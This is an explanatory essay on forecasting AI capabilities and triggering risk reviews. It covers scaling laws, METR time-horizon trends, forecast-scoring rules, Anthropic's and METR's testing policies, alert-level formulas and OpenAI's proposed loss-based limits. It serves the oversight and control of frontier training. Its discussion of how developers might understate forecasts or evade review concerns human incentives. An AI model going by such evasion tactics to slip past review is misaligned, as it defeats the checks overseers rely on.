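The new review body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers say their work isn't dangerous. AI companies could do the same. In the 1,000-run example, the input trigger leaves about 944 runs unflagged, including 4 dangerous ones. A random audit of a quarter of these would cover 236 runs and find one dangerous run on average, with about a 32% chance of finding none. One clean audit is therefore only weak evidence that a trigger works, though several years of clean audits would be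 fairly good evidence.

Many scientists dislike the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Both objections arise because the policy dropped the lists. A rule about risk can cover surprises like mousepox, but researchers can't easily tell in advance whether it covers their work.

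The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review groups. ASPR plans to have a federally funded research centre run the review body and will give details later. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review process are in place.

### Where AI differs from pathogen research

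Reviewers can usually learn more from a proposal in biology than from one in AI. Virologists have to name the virus and the change they want to make, and other experts can often guess what might happen. Dangerous abilities in AI often come from general training, so they tend to appear unexpectedly, as the mousepox result did, and this makes s lower for AI.

Tests are more informative in AI than in virology, which makes t higher. To find out whether a modified flu virus spreads between mammals, a laboratory has to make the virus and infect animals, and animals are only a rough guide to people. AI evaluators can run a hacking test hundreds of times on the actual model, against the same kinds of software an attacker would target.

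Both differences favour output triggers, but w may also be higher for AI, because a new model can start work in a company's systems within days, whereas a virus in a secure laboratory does no harm unless it escapes or someone steals it. A thief who copies a model's weights also gets an exact working copy, while someone who steals a virus still needs the skill and equipment to grow it.

A ninety-day wait is tolerable for a research grant that lasts several years, but it would be close to a ban for a team whose runs take three weeks. It would also give the team a strong incentive to describe its runs as harmless.

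American biology policy is also enforced mostly through federal funding. It can't stop privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that doing so would take further action, including legislation. Private companies pay for most frontier AI training, so a funding ban would barely affect them. A biologist usually needs a grant from one organisation and a journal run by another, and either can refuse, whereas an AI company can propose a run, pay for it and use the model internally without anyone else's agreement.

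## How well capabilities can be forecast before training

Reviewers could learn much more from a training plan if it came with a reliable forecast of what the finished model will be able to do. They could then weigh evidence about its abilities while it is still possible to prevent a dangerous model from being created. Developers already make forecasts for commercial reasons, because a training run can cost tens of millions of dollars. They are good at forecasting how well a model will predict text but much worse at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do, which is what a risk review mostly depends on.

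### Extrapolating the loss

Pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.4 to about 25%.

As training compute grows, loss tends to fall along a curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is the compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the team used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. To make a forecast, a team trains several small models with the method it plans to use, fits a, b and c to their losses, and puts the planned compute into the formula.

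Suppose a team is planning the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier example. It does three small runs and gets losses of 2.000 at 10²¹ FLOP, 1.794 at 10²² and 1.631 at 10²³ (these are invented numbers). The curve through those points is

L(C) = (C / 10²¹)^(−0.1) + 1

which gives a loss of 1.375 for the full run, although that run uses 180 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. Small measurement errors do little damage. If the middle run had come out at 1.799, the best-fitting c would have been 0.8 instead of 1, but the forecast would have moved only to 1.349.

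A common version of the formula, given in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), has separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of data. This is useful when two plans use the same compute but divide it differently.

The best-known public test is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a body of internal code, without using any partial results from the run. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was very accurate. Outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size, data or compute. Still, loss forecasting is now routine, and Kaplan describes loss as a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

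### Turning loss into ability

A low loss doesn't hurt anyone, so the team has to convert it into a score on tasks. Researchers often use an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^((L − m) / w))

Here m is the loss at which a model succeeds half the time, and w sets how gradually the score rises as the loss falls. Suppose w is 0.03 for some set of hacking tasks, and the team's largest small model, with a loss of 1.631, fails all 100 of its attempts. That result is unsurprising whether m is 1.45, where the model would succeed about once in 420 attempts, or 1.30, where it would succeed about once in 60,000. But at the forecast loss of 1.375, the full-size model would succeed 92% of the time if m is 1.45 and 8% of the time if m is 1.30. The team therefore doesn't know whether the full-size model will be able to hack, even though its forecast of the loss is almost perfect.

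More attempts would help, since ten thousand by the small model would produce about 24 successes if m is 1.45 and probably none if it is 1.30. OpenAI used this idea to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which is informative even when successes are rare, instead of the raw score. OpenAI registered the forecasts before training finished, and they were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

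However, OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of those forecasts, and the hardest tasks matter most to a risk reviewer. Its method also required smaller models to solve each problem at least occasionally. Detecting occasional successes can take thousands of attempts, which would require far more compute for day-long attacks on a test network than for ten-line functions.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

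Some researchers doubted that forecasts like this were possible for the abilities that matter. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones don't, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models isn't enough to predict them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps depend heavily on how researchers grade the answers, and that a jump on one measure can be a smooth improvement on another. For example, a ten-step calculation is correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time gets the whole calculation right 0.1% of the time. That rises to 11% at 80% per step, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. The ability seems to appear suddenly if researchers grade only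 the final answers, even though grading each step would show steady progress.

This is a good reason for evaluators to record partial success, but it only partly answers the worry. Many dangerous tasks really are all or nothing, because an attack that fails at the ninth of ten steps usually gets the attacker very little. Forecasting the success rate of each step to within a few points may also be too imprecise. If the forecast is 90% per step, give or take three points, the chance of completing all ten is between 25% and 48%. Evaluators can also only score the steps of tasks they have thought of beforehand.

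*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why even ordinary multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions in one science set, the raw probability that a model gave to the right answer rose with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75. When the researchers rescaled that probability to compare the right answer with the wrong ones on offer, the share of questions with a correlation that strong fell to about 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer simply as right or wrong.

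Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, up from 10%, but gives one wrong answer 25%, up from 5%. The larger model has improved on the measure that scaling laws predict, but it now gets the question wrong. This mechanism doesn't apply directly to a hacking test, which has no fixed list of wrong answers. Still, if forecasts lose this much accuracy on multiple-choice questions, there is little reason to expect them to do better on long tasks, where a model can go wrong in many more ways.

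### How often task forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, separately checked each of 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found performance to be predictable. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to fit. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell as models improved, went up and down, or jumped.

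The details of the experiment mattered too. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The researchers also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Results on one task, a test of common sense, followed a clean curve for one group but rose and fell for the other.

Some of these failures may come from thin data. One task showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but a trend emerged across a wider range. The models were also small by current standards, so the 39% doesn't measure how often a frontier developer with better data would succeed. The tasks were mostly easy, though. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers hadn't tested earlier forecasting methods on hard reasoning problems such as graduate-level science and olympiad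 programming.

Capability forecasts are more accurate when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, though the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly between tasks. This is encouraging for a developer that repeats its last training method at a larger scale, but less helpful for one that changes the data. A new data mix is therefore one reason for a reviewer to look more closely.

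### Forecasting from published models

Outsiders can't do a company's small runs, but they can look for patterns in the models that already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They took many models' scores on many benchmarks and looked for a single number per model that would explain as much of the variation in scores as possible. That number explained about 80% of it, so it works reasonably well as a measure of general ability. An S-shaped curve then converts it into a score on a particular benchmark.

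The other 20% is a problem for risk reviews because it would include a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. Researchers also have to test some members of a new model family before they can use the method on it.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods of this kind. They fitted each method to the older of 38 models and checked how well it forecast the best scores among the newer ones. The most accurate method used release date to predict the measure of general ability, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Replacing the general measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answers better, gave an error of about 10 points. Predicting the benchmark score directly from training compute gave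 an error of about 12 points. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts made a year ahead would be.

Release date was a more useful predictor than compute. It reflects better methods as well as bigger budgets, so it is a sensible basis for forecasting the industry's capabilities next year. But it can't help reviewers choose among runs that finish in the same month, because those runs all have the same date.

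### How dated forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the performance of AI agents on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has real software bugs, Cybench has cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench has machine-learning research tasks. They made forecasts for agents with simple tools on all three benchmarks. For the first two, they also made forecasts for agents with the best tools anyone had built.

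Other forecasters have focused on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives two forecasts of the time horizon for the end of 2026, one made in January and one in March. METR's most recent figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes a forecast from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. A commenter checked that forecast in August 2025 on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread.

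| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 with the best tools, 54% with simple ones | Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | 66% on Cybench in January 2026 with the best tools, 55% with simple ones | In February, Anthropic reported nearly 100% for Opus 4.6, with 30 tries per task |
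| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026 | By November, models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, probably between 15 and 40 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |

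The best-tools forecast for software was about six points too high. The one for hacking was probably too low, which is the more worrying error for a risk review. The hacking gap is smaller than it looks, though, because allowing thirty tries per task raises a model's score. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

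Cotra's January forecast looks good so far. She raised it after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than double the previous model's. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her higher forecast now looks too high, though the comparison isn't entirely fair to her because the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks and covers only public models.

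People who expected a sudden jump in 2025 were also too early. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found reasonably compelling arguments that time horizons could reach 8 hours by that August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at the long-run rate, with the horizon doubling about every 210 days, would then have given too low a forecast of about 10 hours by November 2026. The 2025 rate, which many people thought might be a blip, was a doubling about every 135 days and would have given about 24 hours, close to what METR found.

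### What METR's trend can predict

Kinniment and colleagues report that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. If H₀ is today's horizon, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t / 3.6)

as long as the trend continues. That is a tenfold increase each year, so 27 hours would become about 270.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in several ways to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Even so, a 10% error in the doubling time would put growth over a year anywhere from 8-fold to 13-fold. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. People differ a lot in how quickly they finish a task, and a systematic error as large as those differences would shift the horizons by a factor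 of 2.3 in either direction.

These figures are still useful for planning. Suppose a company thinks its hacking tests will stop being informative once models can do 100-hour tasks. From today's estimate of 27 hours, that will take about seven months. If today's true horizon is 2.3 times higher, it will take only two and a half months, and if it is 2.3 times lower, about eleven, so the company should start building harder tests now.

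However, the same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend also doesn't cover every kind of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

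The trend is even less informative about a single run. It describes the best models at a given time, so it yields the same forecast for a company's next flagship, a small fine-tune and a failed experiment. In the bug-fixing example, a reviewer who consulted METR's chart on day 0 would have learned only that models in general were getting better at long software tasks, which they presumably already knew.

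### Why forecasting has become harder

Pretraining loss was a better guide to a finished model's abilities when OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts than it is now. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam performance seemed to come mostly from pretraining, and that the reinforcement learning afterwards made little difference. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger source of ability, and a forecast of pretraining loss doesn't include what it adds.

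OpenAI's figures show that models can become much more capable while their loss barely changes. Its chief scientist published the figures in November 2026, partly to support a proposal for shared limits on development (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Almost three years later, GPT-5.2's loss was little different, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A reviewer who had known these losses in advance would have expected almost no progress in a period when models went from answering questions to fixing real software on their own.

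A model with lower loss can be less capable. In Kaplan's figures, as oaoage reports them, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 compared with 149). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated the effect for models anyone can download. Among 19 reasoning models released over 18 months, ability at a given loss rose about 52% as fast as ability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doesn't assume, roughly half of current progress doesn't show up in loss.

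Pretraining has started to improve quickly again, and it isn't clear what capabilities that will bring. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. A reviewer would want to know which capabilities, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Companies can't easily pool their experience either, because each measures loss on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains.

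A team can make a separate forecast for reinforcement learning by plotting scores from short runs and extending the curve. But this mostly forecasts performance on the tasks the team is training on. In the earlier example, it could have predicted the bug-repair scores fairly well without indicating anything about hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Software can also check the results of many hacking tasks, since an attack either works or doesn't. As a rough guide, reviewers can therefore reasonably expect surprises in hacking sooner than in work that needs human judgement.

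The tools a model is given add more uncertainty. With Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while the best public setup for the same model fixed 62%. They forecast a score of 90% in March 2026 with the best tools and in January 2028 with standard ones. Forecasting a model's ability therefore also requires forecasting the tools other people will build for it.

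The computation available when a model is used matters in a similar way. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. A forecaster who doesn't state the number of attempts could honestly describe the same model as harmless or dangerous.

One sensible response is to forecast the best result anyone is likely to get from a given amount of training, rather than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes this approach because post-training makes models with similar compute differ widely. It suits a risk review, where the upper end of the range matters most. But a new method can raise the upper limit, and a curve fitted to old models won't show by how much.

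### Forecasting rare behaviour in a finished model

Forecasting gets easier once the model exists. A company may test a model with a thousand dangerous requests and find that it refuses them all, then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate what will happen at the larger scale.

For each request in the test, they measure the probability that the model will give a harmful answer, which can be tiny without being zero. They then look at how the worst of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. If p is the probability for the worst request in a set of n, they find that

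−log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n

Suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 requests gets one in every 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, and by the formula it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in requests. It will be −2.25 for 10,000 requests and about −1.7 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 requests should get a harmful answer about once in 50 tries.

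Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across their tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety test. The forecasts are sensitive to which requests are in the test, and they assume that real users will send similar ones, which is false if an attacker invents a new kind of request.

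*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took the idea further. It divided 7,725 requests into two groups and used measurements from the smaller group to estimate the risk in the larger. Neither this method nor the earlier one helps a company decide whether to train a model. Both are useful later, when a model has behaved well in testing and the company has to decide how widely to release it.

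### What a reviewer can rely on

Developers can forecast a large run's pretraining loss well from small runs if they use the same method and data for both. A reviewer can treat that forecast as a reasonable guide to how strong the model will be before reinforcement learning begins.

Forecasters can roughly predict general ability, including average scores across many benchmarks and the time horizon of the best models, perhaps a year ahead. Their errors are around ten percentage points or several months of progress. A company can use these forecasts to plan when to have harder tests and stronger security ready, but they are too imprecise to clear a model that might end up near a capability threshold.

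Nobody can yet forecast a specific dangerous ability that earlier and smaller models show no sign of, or the side effects of a new kind of reinforcement learning. The bug-fixing run had both problems. Its team could have had some warning only if someone had kept testing the company's weaker models for hacking, with enough attempts to notice the success rate rising from one in 60,000 to one in 400.

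## Requiring a forecast and checking the run against it

A forecast requirement is a rule that developers must write down, before a run starts, what abilities they expect the model to have and how sure they are. Even an inaccurate forecast is useful. If the model scores far above it, the people who know the model best have misjudged it, which is a good reason to pause and investigate even if the model is still well below every capability threshold.

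### What the forecast should contain

The company should decide which abilities every forecast covers, because a team left to itself will list the ones it is working on. The team in the bug-fixing example would have had no reason to mention hacking. Suppose the company instead makes every team forecast scores on the same three tests, each marked out of 100. The bug-fixing team might write this:

| Ability | Starting model's score | Expected score (90% range) | Capability threshold | Chance of crossing it | Pause if a snapshot scores above |
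|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 61 | 70 (64–76) | None | n/a | 76 |
| Hacking | 38 | 42 (36–48) | 70 | 1% | 48 |
| Automated AI research | 35 | 38 (32–44) | 75 | Under 1% | 44 |

With a 90% range, the team expects a result above the upper end about one time in twenty. A bell curve fitted to the hacking range would give almost no chance of reaching 70. The team writes 1% anyway, because the curve could be wrong.

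The forecast should also list the evidence behind it, such as results from small runs or earlier runs with the same method, and what is different this time. It must also specify the tools and the number of attempts, since both can change a score a lot. In a risk review, the cautious choice is to assume the best tools anyone is likely to build, although Pimpale and colleagues call their forecasts for agents with simple tools the conservative ones.

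The chance of crossing a threshold determines what happens before the run. For example, the company might approve runs automatically below 1%, have a reviewer read the plan between 1% and 10%, and require the stronger safeguards before starting any run above 10%. The last column determines what happens during the run. Suppose the company tests a snapshot every five days, and the hacking score is 46 on day 5 and 62 on day 10. The run pauses on day 10, two days before the model could have broken into a hardened system and 20 days before reviewers restricted the model in the original timeline.

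### Scoring forecasts afterwards

A standard way to score a stated probability is the Brier score

penalty = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Honest forecasters get the lowest penalty on average. If the true chance of crossing a threshold is 20%, a team that says 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16, and a team that says 2% has one of 0.19.

That difference is small, and crossings are rare, so a company could take years to notice a team that understates the chance of one. If each run has a 5% chance of crossing a threshold, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 runs will, in which case a team that forecast 1% every time would seem accurate.

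Ranges provide evidence much faster because every run tests them. Let u be the upper end of the range and y the actual score. The company could charge the team

19 × (y − u) if the score is above u

u − y if the score is below u

This penalty is lowest on average when the score has a 5% chance of exceeding u. If the upper end is 48, a result of 42 gives a penalty of 6 points and a result of 55 gives 133. The company can also count how many results are above the upper end. Among 100 forecasts, about 5 results should be, and 15 would be strong evidence that the forecasts are too low. That evidence is weaker if many of the forecasts are for the same runs, because one unexpectedly good model can put several results above the upper end at once.

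### Deterring low forecasts

A team that wants to avoid a review has a reason to forecast low, and a bad score months later won't deter it much. A better deterrent is to approve the run only up to the upper end of the team's forecast. If the team gives 48 as the upper end but expects 50, the run has a better than even chance of being interrupted. An interruption that leaves ten thousand chips idle would cost $480,000 a day at the prices used earlier, so the team would usually do better to forecast honestly and go through the review while other jobs use the chips.

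This creates the opposite temptation, to write a range so wide that no result could exceed it. But a high upper end usually means a higher stated chance of crossing a threshold, which brings more review before the run, and the scoring rule also penalizes ranges that are wider than necessary. The incentives to widen and narrow the range won't cancel exactly, so it helps to have someone outside the team make a second forecast from the same evidence and to have reviewers use the higher of the two.

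Teams can also make a low forecast come true by testing the model badly. Other staff should therefore run the tests, using the tools and number of attempts that the forecast specified. If a team's results are repeatedly four points above its central forecasts, reviewers can add four points to its next forecast. They shouldn't punish a team for a single honest forecasting error, though, because that would give teams a reason to hide later errors.

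### How Anthropic spaced its tests

Checking a run against its forecast requires tests at set intervals. The best-known rule for these comes from Anthropic's September 2023 policy, which required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, kept the fourfold rule and extended the period to six months. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model qualified if it was at least four times ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The company's responsible scaling officer could also order full testing at any time. Anthropic aimed to finish testing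 and make a decision within about a month of a model qualifying.

Because effective compute depends on performance, the trigger amounted to a test result expressed in units of compute, so it accounted for better methods. Anthropic had no such measure for fine-tuning and used elapsed time instead. That was a reasonable compromise when fine-tuning added little, but reinforcement learning has since produced some of the largest gains, and a rule like this could leave them untested for up to six months.

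Version 2.2 also required testers to make informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next round of testing. Anthropic described this kind of forecasting as an open research question and said it wanted to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk. The policy didn't specify what would happen if a forecast was wrong.

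Other parts were stricter. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If a model was just below a threshold, the scaling officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. And if a model needed security that the company didn't yet have, the company would pause pretraining on any other model that became equally capable.

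Version 3, from February 2026, moved the emphasis from these fixed intervals to periodic risk reports.

### METR's template for companies behind the frontier

A company whose models are well behind the best can forecast more easily, because others have already trained models at the levels it is approaching. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for such companies, with blanks to fill in.

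The company sets two groups of limits on benchmark scores. One covers general ability, with limits safely below the scores of the best models of early 2024, and the other covers biology, hacking and AI research. Inexpensive tests are enough as long as the company's models score below all the limits and have no special training on biological data. The company also has to fit scaling laws to its results and forecast how much training compute would take a model past the limits. It shares these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months, and periodically tells its chief executive and staff when it expects a model to pass the limits.

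Suppose a company's latest model used 3 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 36 on a hacking benchmark. If scores rise 6 points each time compute doubles and the limit is 60, a model would reach the limit after four doublings, at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the forecast could be five points too low, a model could reach the limit at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company should have its stronger measures ready before it plans a run of that size.

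These stronger measures include a "pre-scaleup safety case", a written argument that the next increase in training won't take the model past a dangerous threshold unless the necessary safeguards are in place. A third party has to approve the safety case, and the company must not continue development beyond the amount of training the safety case allows. The company repeats its full evaluation after a fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months, as in Anthropic's version 2.2.

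This goes further than Anthropic's informal forecasts, because the forecast determines how much training the company may do. METR warns that this part of the template may be inadequate for developers of the most advanced models. The benchmark limits are also old, and many companies that were behind the frontier when METR set the limits will have passed them by now. The method still works with updated limits, but only if a company trains its next model in much the same way as its last.

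### Setting an alert level

A company that starts preparing safeguards only when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold starts too late, because the model may have crossed it at any time since the previous test. The company therefore needs an alert level, a lower score at which it has to act. METR's template asks companies to publish similar "early warning thresholds", below which they are confident that a model isn't dangerous. Anthropic's version 2.2 set one for automated research at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, its next security standard by the time its models reached that point.

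The alert level should be low enough that a model just under it today will probably still be under the capability threshold at the next test:

A = T − g × log₂(k) − z × σ

T is the capability threshold, and g is the number of points a model gains each time effective compute doubles. The company tests after every k-fold increase in effective compute, so log₂(k) is the number of doublings between tests. σ is the standard error of the forecast, and z depends on how confident the company wants to be.

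Take the hacking test from earlier, with its threshold of 70, and suppose scores rise 6 points per doubling. The company tests after every fourfold increase, which is two doublings, so it expects 12 points of growth between tests. The standard error is 5 points. For 95% confidence that the model won't reach the threshold, z is 1.645, because only errors in one direction matter, and the allowance for error is 8.2 points:

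A = 70 − 12 − 8.2 = 49.8

The company should therefore act when a model scores about 50, which gives a safety margin of about 20 points.

The standard error has to cover everything that could make the forecast wrong. If the test has a standard error of 3 points and growth has an independent standard error of 4 points, the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The company should also add any error from weak elicitation. If weak elicitation always lowers scores by about the same amount, the company should subtract that amount separately.

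More frequent tests allow a higher alert level, and therefore fewer false alarms. If the error stays the same, the levels are:

| Tests after every | Expected growth between tests | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold increase | 6 points | 55.8 |
| 4-fold increase | 12 points | 49.8 |
| 8-fold increase | 18 points | 43.8 |

The company can also use the formula to set how much a particular model may grow before its next test. A model that scores 55 is above the alert level for fourfold tests, but it can still grow by (70 − 55 − 8.2) / 6 = 1.1 doublings, or about 2.2-fold. This is a more exact version of the discretion that Anthropic gave its scaling officer. If training continues during the tests and the review, that growth counts toward the limit.

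A company that tests at fixed intervals has to keep checking how fast its models improve. In Anthropic's example, effective compute ordinarily grows 9-fold a year, so it triples in six months. The expected gain on this test is then 9.5 points, which puts the alert level at about 52. At twice that speed, effective compute grows 9-fold in six months, the expected gain is 19 points, and the alert level should be about 43. A company that kept the old level could clear a model that scored 52, even though its score would be expected to reach 71, above the threshold, before the next test.

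The industry's growth rate has already changed once. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change around April 2024. A rule based on effective compute works better when the rate changes, because faster progress brings the next test sooner.

An alert level also needs a test that any dangerous model would pass and a harmless one would struggle to pass. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, warns that such tests are becoming scarce. It considers testing models on unsolved problems instead. The answers couldn't have leaked into the training data, but results on open mathematics problems would be weak evidence about whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

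### When ability jumps

Suppose a model scores 45, well under the alert level, and the company expects it to score 57 at the next scheduled test. Before that test, a new kind of reinforcement learning raises its score to 75. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 5, a score that high should occur about once in 6,000 intervals. Real jumps are far more common than that, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview's attacks on Firefox. The standard error is usually estimated from past periods of ordinary growth, which a new method can make irrelevant.

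A bigger safety margin would solve this, but nearly every run would then count as an emergency. To allow for a 30-point jump as well as the usual error, the company would have to set the alert level at about 32, which is below the starting model's score in the bug-fixing example.

Testing more often only when a jump is more likely, such as after a change in the reward, the data or the tools, requires fewer tests than testing often throughout the run. If the 30-point rise is steady and the company tests five snapshots during the run, the scores will be 51, 57, 63, 69 and 75. The first is already above the alert level, with 19 points to spare. But if the whole jump comes between two snapshots, no alert level will help, and the company has to rely on isolation and security put in place before the run began.

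### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on loss

Forecasts of task scores are unreliable, but developers can forecast pretraining loss well, so a limit could be based on that instead. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind. Companies would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and wouldn't cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

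Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.14, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.70 is a perplexity of about 2.01.

Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict an enormous body of data. Progress in that process should therefore indicate progress in AI generally. OpenAI has tracked that progress privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief. Publishing the figures showed competitors where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The figures add to that urgency, because OpenAI's pretraining losses fell steeply in 2026. The company thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could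 conceivably come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news.

The limits have to apply to every company because one that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

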